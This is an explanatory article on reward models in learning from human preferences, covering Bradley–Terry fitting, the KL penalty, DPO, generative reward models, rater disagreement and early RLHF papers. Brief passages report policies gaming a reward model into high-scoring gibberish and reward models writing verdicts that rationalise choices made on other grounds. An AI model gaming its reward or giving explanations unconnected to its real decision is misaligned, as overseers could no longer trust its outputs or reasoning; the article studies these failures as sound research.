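# Reward models and the alternatives in learning from human preferences for language model fine-tuning

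## Preference labels and the responses they leave unlabelled

Fine-tuning on human preferences is a stage in training chat models. People read two or more of a language model's responses to the same request and mark the one they like best. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model to write more responses like the ones they chose. The technique suits aims that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or the right amount of detail in an explanation. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to train ChatGPT in 2022.

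People can label only a tiny share of the responses that a language model might give. RLHF fits a second model, the reward model, to those labels so that it can score any other response. Two other approaches use no reward model. One trains the language model on the labelled responses alone, and the other gets a new label for each response the model writes during training. The choice between these approaches depends on how well judgements about a few responses generalise to the rest.

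### Prompts, responses and policies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the response. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, so a language model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Seen this way, the model is called a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule for choosing actions.

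A language model that has been pretrained only on web text continues whatever text it is given. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the version without fine-tuning produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about senators, executive orders and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, a fine-tuned model, answered in two sentences.

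Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) accounts for much of that change. It trains the model on prompts paired with example responses, often written by paid writers, and raises the probability of each token in those responses. Preference training usually starts with two copies of the resulting model. Training continues to change one copy, called the policy, while the other stays frozen as the reference model so that trainers can measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

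### Why people compare responses

Supervised fine-tuning could in principle be sufficient if people wrote enough good answers. Writing them is slow and expensive, and examples show a model what to imitate but not what to avoid. Lambert observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The data for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training methods ChatGPT largely shared, reflected this difference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 13,000 prompts with written responses, 33,000 prompts for which labellers had ranked the model's own responses, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

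People use numbers differently from one another and from one occasion to the next, which reduces the extra information that scoring each response would seem to give over a simple choice. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper, found in first trials that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Hugging Face's introduction, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, likewise explains that responses are ranked because people's differing values make their scores noisy and uncalibrated.

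*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) measures how differently experts use a rating scale, though they were judging aesthetic quality and not text. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale, and their shares of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings differed much less. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 when it came from pairs, and at 0.71 to 0.87 when it came from scores. So most of the disagreement was in how the experts used the scale, and pairwise comparisons don't involve one.

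A preference label records a prompt, the response that was chosen and the one that was rejected. Some labelling forms also record how strong the preference is, but training commonly uses only its direction. The label is purely relative, so both responses may be wrong and the chosen one just less bad.

Comparisons are also noisy. In Ziegler and colleagues' project, researchers who each picked the best of four texts agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. People also sometimes change their own choices. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where their first preference had been strong and 58.6% where it had been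 slight.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Turning noisy choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. Nearly all work in this field borrows one from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, statisticians who published it in 1952 and whose model also serves to rank sports teams. Each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x, y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

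$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. The probability for the higher-scoring response rises to about 0.73 when the scores differ by 1, 0.88 when they differ by 2 and 0.95 when they differ by 3. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is only meaningful relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt. For a choice of the best of four responses, the formula's denominator adds up four terms instead of two. Fitting a reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

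The formula also helps interpret the retest result above. If a person prefers one response with probability $p$ each time, two independent choices agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. That equals 0.68 when $p$ is 0.8, which corresponds to a score difference of about 1.4. The split between strong and slight preferences shows that pairs are not all equally close, as this calculation assumes, but the result still suggests that many of the differences a reward model has to learn are small compared with the noise.

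A single hidden score per response is a strong assumption. If response A scores 1 higher than B, and B scores 1 higher than C, then A must score 2 higher than C, and people should choose A over C 88% of the time. Real preferences need not be this consistent, and Lambert notes that people can even prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooling labels from different people can also hide disagreement. If half the labellers want short answers and half want long ones, the fitted scores come out nearly equal, just as they would if nobody cared about length.

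### Counting what the labels miss

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 20 tokens, roughly one sentence. Each position allows 50,000 choices, so the number of possible responses to a single prompt is

$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

In 2022 Hugging Face put the usual amount of data for a reward model at about 50,000 labelled preferences. These cover at most 100,000 responses, spread over many prompts. Even if all those responses answered the same prompt, they would make up about one in $10^{89}$ of the possible responses.

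Fine-tuning on human preferences can work even when people label only a tiny fraction of the possible responses. Ziegler and colleagues had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens write 24-token continuations of passages from books, so each passage had about $10^{113}$ possible continuations. They used 5,000 human comparisons to train the model to write more vividly descriptive text, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

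One reason is that almost all of those token sequences are gibberish that no trained model would write. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how strongly models concentrate probability on a small share of sequences. It uses the branching factor, the effective number of choices per token, $B = e^{H/N}$, where $H$ is the entropy (the spread) of the distribution over responses and $N$ is the length. A model that always chose evenly between two tokens would have a branching factor of 2. Fine-tuning Meta's Llama models for chat cut the factor by two to five times overall, and by up to ten times at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2.

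Over 20 tokens, a steady factor of 12 gives about $4 \times 10^{21}$ effective responses, and a factor of 1.2 gives only 38. Over 500 tokens, however, a steady factor of 1.2 gives about $4 \times 10^{39}$. Yang and colleagues found that the factor usually falls further as a response goes on, so this last figure is somewhat too high. But their sampling left out the least likely tokens at each step, so the measure doesn't count rare responses.

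The number of labels therefore matters less than what researchers call coverage, which is how well the responses people have labelled match those the policy is likely to write. Coverage can be good at first and become poor as training changes what the policy writes. A label also provides some information about similar responses, and how much depends on the model that learns from it.

### Three ways to deal with the gap

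In RLHF, the reward model estimates human preferences for responses that have no label. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Scoring takes some computation but no human time, so training can use far more responses than people could read. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million responses. They had 60,000 human labels for summarisation, or one for every 33 responses, and one for every 400 for the style tasks.

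Training can instead use only the labelled responses, working directly on the stored pairs to make each chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method of this kind, needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. But it provides no direct signal about responses outside the dataset.

As in RLHF, the policy writes responses during training, but each one gets its own label instead of an estimate from a reward model fitted to old labels. People could not keep up with 2 million responses a run, so most labels have to come from a judge (a language model prompted to grade responses) or an automatic checker, such as a program that tests whether code runs correctly.

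All three approaches produce a policy that must respond to prompts that were not in its training data. In use, there is normally no labeller or reward model to correct it, and its responses depend on the parameters it learned in training. All three therefore rely on generalisation, but they differ in which model generalises and from what signal.

A reward model generalises from the labelled responses to new ones, and the policy then generalises from the reward model's scores to new prompts. A policy trained directly on stored pairs has to do both using only the labels. Labelling new responses during training removes the need to estimate the quality of responses to the training prompts, provided the labels are right, but the policy still has to generalise to new prompts. If a judge model supplies the labels, it also relies on some generalisation from its own training data.

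A reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from the labels and its pretraining on text. To help, it must either generalise from the labels to unlabelled responses more accurately than the policy would, or turn the labels into a signal that the policy can learn from more effectively.

### Offline training, online training and the KL penalty

Training is offline when the policy learns from a fixed set of labelled responses, and online when it learns from responses it has just generated. Basic DPO is offline, while RLHF and methods that collect labels on the policy's new responses are online.

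Some authors also use "online" and "offline" to describe how labels are collected. The survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls RLHF offline when it uses only preference labels gathered in advance, and online when it can gather more along the way. Ordinary RLHF can be online in how it generates responses but mostly offline in how it collects labels. InstructGPT's policy trained on its own new responses, but most of the comparisons used to train its reward model were of responses from earlier models that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

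Fresh labels matter more for some tasks than for others. Ziegler and colleagues compared policies trained with reward models that kept receiving new labels against policies whose reward models had only labels on the original model's responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policies trained with new labels 71% of the time. The style tasks showed no clear difference, perhaps because a model needs very little data to recognise a style.

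Trainers also limit how far the policy can move from its starting point, the reference model. They most often use a KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each response the policy writes, the training program takes the natural logarithm of its probability under the policy and subtracts the natural logarithm of its probability under the reference model. It multiplies the difference by a chosen coefficient and subtracts the result from the reward. If a response is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty reduces its reward by 2.3 times the coefficient. A larger coefficient keeps the policy closer to the reference model but leaves less room to increase the reward.

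Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to help preserve variety in the policy's responses and to discourage the policy from moving to text on which the reward model's scores are no longer valid. In the style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style. Hugging Face warns that without such a limit, training can produce gibberish that gets a high score. However, the penalty measures only distance from the reference model, and a response can be close to that model and still get the wrong score.

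## How a reward model is trained and used

A reward model learns from comparisons between responses, and labellers often compare more than two at a time. For InstructGPT, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairwise preference labels, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These labels overlap because each response appears in several pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, learning details of the training examples that didn't carry over to new ones. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one training step solved the problem and meant the model had to process each response only once.

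### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model has to process text, so trainers build it from a language model, often the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and an output layer converts the hidden state into a value for every token in the vocabulary. Trainers replace that output layer with one that converts the hidden state into a single number. Ziegler and colleagues used a model with a hidden state of 1,280 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the original output layer used about 64 million weights and the new one used 1,280.

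The new layer starts with random weights, and training adjusts it together with the pretrained layers beneath it. Lambert explains that the score usually comes from the hidden state at the last token, after the model has processed the prompt and the whole response. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to score responses from a 175-billion-parameter policy, which saved computation and avoided the instability they had seen when training larger reward models.

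Training then minimises the following loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry formula, so the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.69 if both responses have the same score, 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. The correction is larger when the model was more wrong. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of 0.12 when the chosen response scores 2 higher and 0.88 when it scores 2 lower. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression (a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes) on reward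 differences.

Disagreement among labelers limits how far apart training pushes the scores of two responses. If eight people in ten choose response A over B, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.39 higher. If all ten choose A, the loss keeps falling as A's lead grows, and the model can become far too confident from only ten labels. Lambert reports that trainers most often go through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

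Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of labellers whose data they were not trained on. They divided their labellers into five groups and repeatedly trained on four of them. The models predicted 72.4% of choices by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of choices in the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A perfect predictor could do better than that because it would always predict the more popular response. Its accuracy would range from 73%, if the disagreement was concentrated in a few pairs, to 84%, if it was spread evenly over all of them.

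### Only differences within a prompt count

Adding the same amount to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry probabilities unchanged, so it leaves the loss unchanged too. The amount can be any function $f(x)$ of the prompt:

$$\big[r(x, y_1) + f(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_2) + f(x)\big] = r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only in this way.

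The labels therefore can't show whether a response that scores 3 on one prompt is better than a response that scores 2 on another. Trainers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the responses written by labellers averaged 0, while Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's responses.

What the reward model learns also depends on which responses people compared. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that if every rejected response was obviously bad, the model may learn about format or refusals from the labels but little about subtle factual errors.

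### The objective and its exact solution

In the second stage, the policy learns to earn high scores without moving too far from the reference model. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

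$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

Each response keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one step. Writing the objective as a single sum and substituting $\pi^*$ gives

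$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, which add up to 1.98.

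| | Reward | Reference model | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Average reward | | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.62 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.34 | 1.21 |

Halving $\beta$ squares the multipliers, so C's multiplier rises from 7.39 to 54.6 and C takes most of the probability. Adding 10 to all three rewards would not change the policy, because the extra factor would also appear in $Z(x)$ and cancel. The reward model's arbitrary zero point therefore does not affect the policy. A response with zero probability under the reference model would stay at zero whatever its reward.

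The formula depends on the score of every response the reference model might write, whether or not anyone has labelled it. If people had compared only A and B, the score of 2 for C would be the reward model's estimate. If C's correct score were 0, the best policy at $\beta = 0.5$ would give it a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.71. Errors of this kind cause over-optimisation.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, because it sums over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by rearranging the formula so that $Z(x)$ cancels. Methods that keep a separate reward model approximate the solution by sampling.

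### Best-of-n sampling and policy gradients

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. A program generates $n$ responses to a prompt, scores them all and returns the highest-scoring one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI paper, used this method as an alternative to reinforcement learning and described the result as "a mildly optimized policy requiring no training". In the three-response example, best-of-4 sampling returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.24, 0.42 and 0.34. With 16 samples, the probability of returning C rises to 0.81. Every user request requires generating and scoring $n$ responses.

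Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. If C's reward were 20 instead of 2, the best-of-n probabilities above would stay the same, but the KL-regularised solution would put almost all the probability on C.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy's parameters so that a single sample is likely to score well. In the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert reduces the update to the product of the direction in which the parameters must move to make a given response more likely and a number for how good that response was. The update makes the response more likely if the number is positive and less likely if it is negative.

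That number is usually the response's advantage, which is how much its reward, minus the KL penalty, exceeds the policy's average. Each update changes the parameters only slightly, and the policy then generates new responses for the next update.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the advantages and how they keep the updates stable. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an additional model to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't need this additional model. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean score from each score, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Subtracting the mean also removes any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt.

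### The case for a reward model

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general argument for the method. They proposed splitting the learning in two, with the reward model learning what to achieve and the policy learning how to achieve it.

The separation saves human effort, because one set of labels can be used to train on as many new responses as the computing budget allows. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward. They replaced the human labellers with a program that classified product reviews as positive or negative and always chose the most positive text. They trained reward models on 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices, then used those models to train policies on 2 million responses. These policies did nearly as well as policies trained with direct access to the classifier, which shows that a limited set of comparisons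 can replace feedback on every response when the preferences are consistent. The test was easier than learning from people, because the classifier was itself a small neural network and its choices were always consistent.

Leike and colleagues also assumed that, for many tasks, people can evaluate a result more easily than they can produce it. A model trained on human examples tends to stay near the level of the people who wrote them, which a model trained on human judgements may exceed. They acknowledged exceptions such as yes-or-no questions, where judging the answer is as hard as giving it, but replied that the assumption holds again if the person also wants an explanation. The assumption is about people, and whether a model also learns to judge more easily than it learns to write is a separate empirical question.

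Keeping the reward model separate from the policy also helps trainers find faults. If a policy behaves badly, they can check whether the reward model scored the bad behaviour highly or the policy failed to find the responses that score well. They can also replace the policy with a more capable one and keep the reward model. Leike and colleagues proposed this approach as a research direction, without guaranteeing that it would succeed.

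### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A reward model that outputs a single number, often called a scalar reward model, cannot work through a difficult comparison in writing. A generative reward model keeps the language model's original output layer, so it can produce text. It reads a prompt and two responses, may write an analysis of them, and then names the better one. Training either raises the probability of the correct choice or uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for reaching it. The format resembles that of a language model used as a judge, but a generative reward model has been trained on the available preference labels.

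A reward model's written analysis may not be the basis for its choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained models to list criteria, compare the responses on each criterion and then pick a winner. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final choice raised the models' agreement with human preferences from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the accuracy of their verdicts on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The models had apparently learned to choose a winner on other grounds and write verdicts that supported it. When Chen and colleagues gave the models good lists of criteria to learn from during training, and had a second model check each verdict without seeing the final choice, agreement rose to 76.7% and verdict accuracy to 65.8%.

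Generative models also don't lead on every test. On RewardBench, a public collection of comparisons, Chen and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter generative model scored 87.2%, while a 27-billion-parameter scalar model scored 93.8%. The generative model led 75.7% to 67.3% on RM-Bench, which checks whether a response's style can sway the reward model. The two models differed in size and training data, so these results don't isolate the effect of generating text.

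*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) offers a closer comparison. They trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same Llama model on the same 40,500 preference labels. The generative model was clearly better at ranking pairs of responses. They then used each reward model to train a policy with GRPO, which needs a number for every response. For the generative model, they followed common practice and used the probability it assigned to the new response being better than a standard one from the same policy.

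Most of the advantage disappeared. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. The policy scored 27.4% before reinforcement learning.

| Source of the reward | 3-billion-parameter reward model | 8-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 30.5% | 33.2% |
| Generative model, probability as score | 31.4% | 35.8% |
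| Generative model, wins against fixed responses | 35.8% | 39.4% |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 37.5% | 41.3% |

On three of the study's four other benchmarks, the larger generative model's probabilities gave slightly worse policies than the scalar scores did. Wang and colleagues explain that after a model writes out an argument for one response, its probability is close to 0 or 1 whether the difference in quality is large or small. GRPO then has little information about which of several good responses is best.

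Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction (RRC), uses the generative model only to compare responses. In the version shown in the table, the model compares each new response with eight responses from a fixed policy, and the reward is proportional to the number of wins. A slightly better response wins one or two more comparisons and a much better one wins many, so the reward has the gradation that the probabilities lacked.

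The generative model ranks responses better than the scalar model but needs more computation. With eight new responses per prompt and eight votes per comparison, it has to write 512 judgements, while a scalar model computes eight scores. The generative model also learned from the human labellers' written explanations, which the scalar model never saw, so its better ranking may come partly from this extra information. This doubt applies less to the results from RRC, because the same generative model gave much better policies when the reward came from its rankings.

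### Raters who disagree

All these methods give each response a single score, though the people who label the responses may want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) examine what that score represents when the labels depend on something the reward model can't see, such as the rater's identity. They prove that if people compare all pairs of responses equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average share of wins against the others.

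Their example is a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to university. Most of the raters come from well-off families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students with low incomes. Suppose mentioning the grant makes an answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of students and 20 units more useful to the other 20%. On average, the mention adds 3.2 units. But four in five labels favor the answer without it, so the Bradley–Terry model scores the answer that mentions the grant 1.39 lower, and training makes such answers rarer.

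Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison label doesn't record how much the rater cares. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a related result that types of rater can't be identified from pairwise labels, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the effect in a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a chatbot to produce harmful content. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for one trained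 on both.

Their alternative, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range indicates that the labels reflect conflicting aims. Ranking responses by a low estimate within the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious ranking, both versions did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary reward model. The experiment tested which responses the reward models scored higher, and didn't train a policy with them.

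### Cyclic preferences

Disagreement can also produce preferences that no set of scores can represent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with three groups of people of nearly equal size. The first group prefers B to A, the second A to C, and the third C to B, and each group has no opinion on the other pairs. About two people in three would then choose B over A, A over C, and C over B. No scores can match all three majorities, because B would have to score higher than itself. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that this limit applies to every reward model, whatever formula connects its scores to choices.

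The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score when the groups are equal in size. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, A scores slightly higher, and a policy that only maximises reward will always answer A. If the first group is slightly larger, the policy will always answer B. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with one that takes two responses and estimates how likely people are to prefer the first. They then train towards a Nash equilibrium, which here is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy gives each response a probability of about one third.

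The KL penalty makes the contrast less stark than the example suggests. If the first group makes up 32.3% of people and the other two 33.8% each, the fitted scores for A, C and B are about 0.01, 0 and −0.01. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives all three equal probability, the exact solution gives them probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%. The policy puts nearly all its probability on one answer only when $\beta$ is much smaller than the differences between the scores.

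There is little evidence on how often real preferences form cycles. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% to 15.3% of cases when comparing long answers, but the judges were three language models rather than people. Cycles in human labels are also hard to interpret, because noise alone creates some. If people choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they will choose A over C 94% of the time. Even though the underlying scores are consistent, collecting one label for each pair will produce a cycle in 7.5% of cases.

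Many developers therefore treat cycles as faults in the data. The pipeline behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, searches for clusters of contradictory labels and corrects them or gives them less weight. This works well if the contradictions are mistakes, but if they come from groups who want different things, it removes the disagreement that the critics want to preserve.

Defenders of the single score also reply that it only needs to rank responses correctly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a correct ranking is enough for methods such as best-of-n sampling, even if the predicted probabilities are wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank responses by their average benefit if people's judgements vary in the same way for every response. That condition is plausible when the variation comes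 from random inattention, but not for the Pell Grant, which divides people much more than most topics. A correct ranking is also not enough for the KL-regularised objective, because the size of the differences between scores affects the policy.

The objection is only a weak argument for training without a reward model. Standard DPO relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption and learns from the same labels, so it also loses a minority's strong preference. Munos and colleagues propose a remedy that still uses a fitted model to judge unlabelled responses, but the model compares them in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time.

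## The papers that made reward models the usual method

Researchers were fitting models to human judgements long before chat assistants existed, first to teach programs simple games and then to train simulated robots and translation systems. OpenAI applied the method to language models between 2019 and 2022, and later papers usually cite that work as evidence that RLHF works. Whether the experiments also show that a reward model is necessary depends on what each one compared it with.

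### Learning from a trainer's key presses

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a method meant to let people with no programming skills teach a program. The trainer watches the program act and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad. TAMER fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback for any action in any situation, and the program takes the action with the highest prediction. If the trainer presses nothing, the model doesn't change, because silence may only mean the trainer has stopped paying attention.

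TAMER picks actions by scoring them directly, without training a separate policy. In Tetris, one of the two test tasks, an action is a final position for the falling piece, so the program can score every option before each move. A language model has far too many possible responses to score them all, so later methods also train a policy to produce responses that score well.

Some earlier systems had passed a person's signals to a reinforcement-learning algorithm as if they were points in a game. Knox and Stone argued that points may arrive long after the action that earned them, while a trainer who presses a key to give feedback has already considered the action's likely consequences. The key press is therefore a direct label on recent behaviour, and predicting it is an ordinary supervised learning problem. The fitted model can also predict the trainer's feedback in situations the trainer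 never saw, and it can still be used after the trainer has left.

Nine people trained Tetris programs, which cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. The best of the published methods that learned from the game's own score cleared about 5 lines at that stage. Those methods did far better in the long run, and one reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Results were similar but less dramatic in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Human feedback gave the programs a faster start. Knox and Stone argued for modeling the trainer, but they didn't test a program that received the same key presses without such a model.

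### Two uses for 800 rated translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested both routes. They wanted to improve a German-to-English translation system using people's judgements of its output, which are cheaper than new professional translations. An earlier attempt by Kreutzer and others had failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings by users of a shopping site, apparently because the ratings were unreliable. This time, 16 students fluent in both languages used a five-point scale to rate 800 translations of sentences from TED talks, and another 14 compared the same translations in pairs.

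The direct method trained the system only on the 800 rated translations, raising the probability of each one according to its rating. The second method fitted a reward estimator to the judgements. The system then generated five new translations of each training sentence and learned from their estimated rewards. Kreutzer and colleagues expected the second method to work better because estimating a reward is simpler than learning to translate, and a fitted estimator can supply unlimited feedback.

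The table shows the results in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. In the simulated runs, a program replaced the human raters and scored the translations against references.

| Training method | Human feedback | Simulated feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Direct training on 800 translations | 27.5 | 27.5 |
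| Reward estimator fitted to comparisons | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward estimator fitted to ratings | 28.1 | 28.2 |
| Correct score for every new translation | | 32.5 |

The reward estimator roughly doubled the gain from the human ratings, from 0.5 to 1.1 points, but some of this advantage may come from extra data. To keep the estimator from overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues also trained it on 90,000 automatically scored translations of other texts, which made up about four in five of its training batches. The translation system had already learned from 5.9 million sentence pairs of the same general kind, but the direct route gave it no scores for flawed translations beyond the 800.

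In the last row, the system received a correct score for every new translation and gained 5.5 points, about five times as much as with the best estimator. Generating new translations was therefore useful, but the estimator's accuracy limited how much the system could learn from them.

The ratings produced a better estimator than the comparisons did, contrary to the usual argument for comparing responses. Raters agreed with one another about equally on both tasks. Correcting the ratings for how each person used the scale improved agreement, but pairwise choices can't be corrected this way.

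### Comparing clips of robots and games

Kreutzer and colleagues took their formula for pairwise choices from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which OpenAI and DeepMind had published a year earlier. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks where people can recognise good performance but can't easily specify it, such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A reward formula based on a robot's sensors might encourage behaviour that nobody wanted, and people can't easily demonstrate a movement for a robot whose body is very unlike their own.

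The method in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" runs three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts in a game or simulation, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more predicted reward. In the second, a person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better clip, calls a tie or says they can't tell. In the third, the reward predictor trains on the comparisons collected so far and supplies updated rewards to the policy.

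The predictor gives a reward to each moment of play. The sum over a clip serves as the clip's score in the Bradley–Terry formula, so a single judgement about 25 steps of a game becomes feedback on individual actions. Three details made the predictor more robust or changed how it used labels:

- **Several predictors.** The reward was the average from three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons.
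- **An allowance for slips.** The method assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so it never predicted a choice with more than 95% confidence.
- **Choice of clips.** The program chose the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, out of ten times as many candidates. This approximation made results worse on some tasks.

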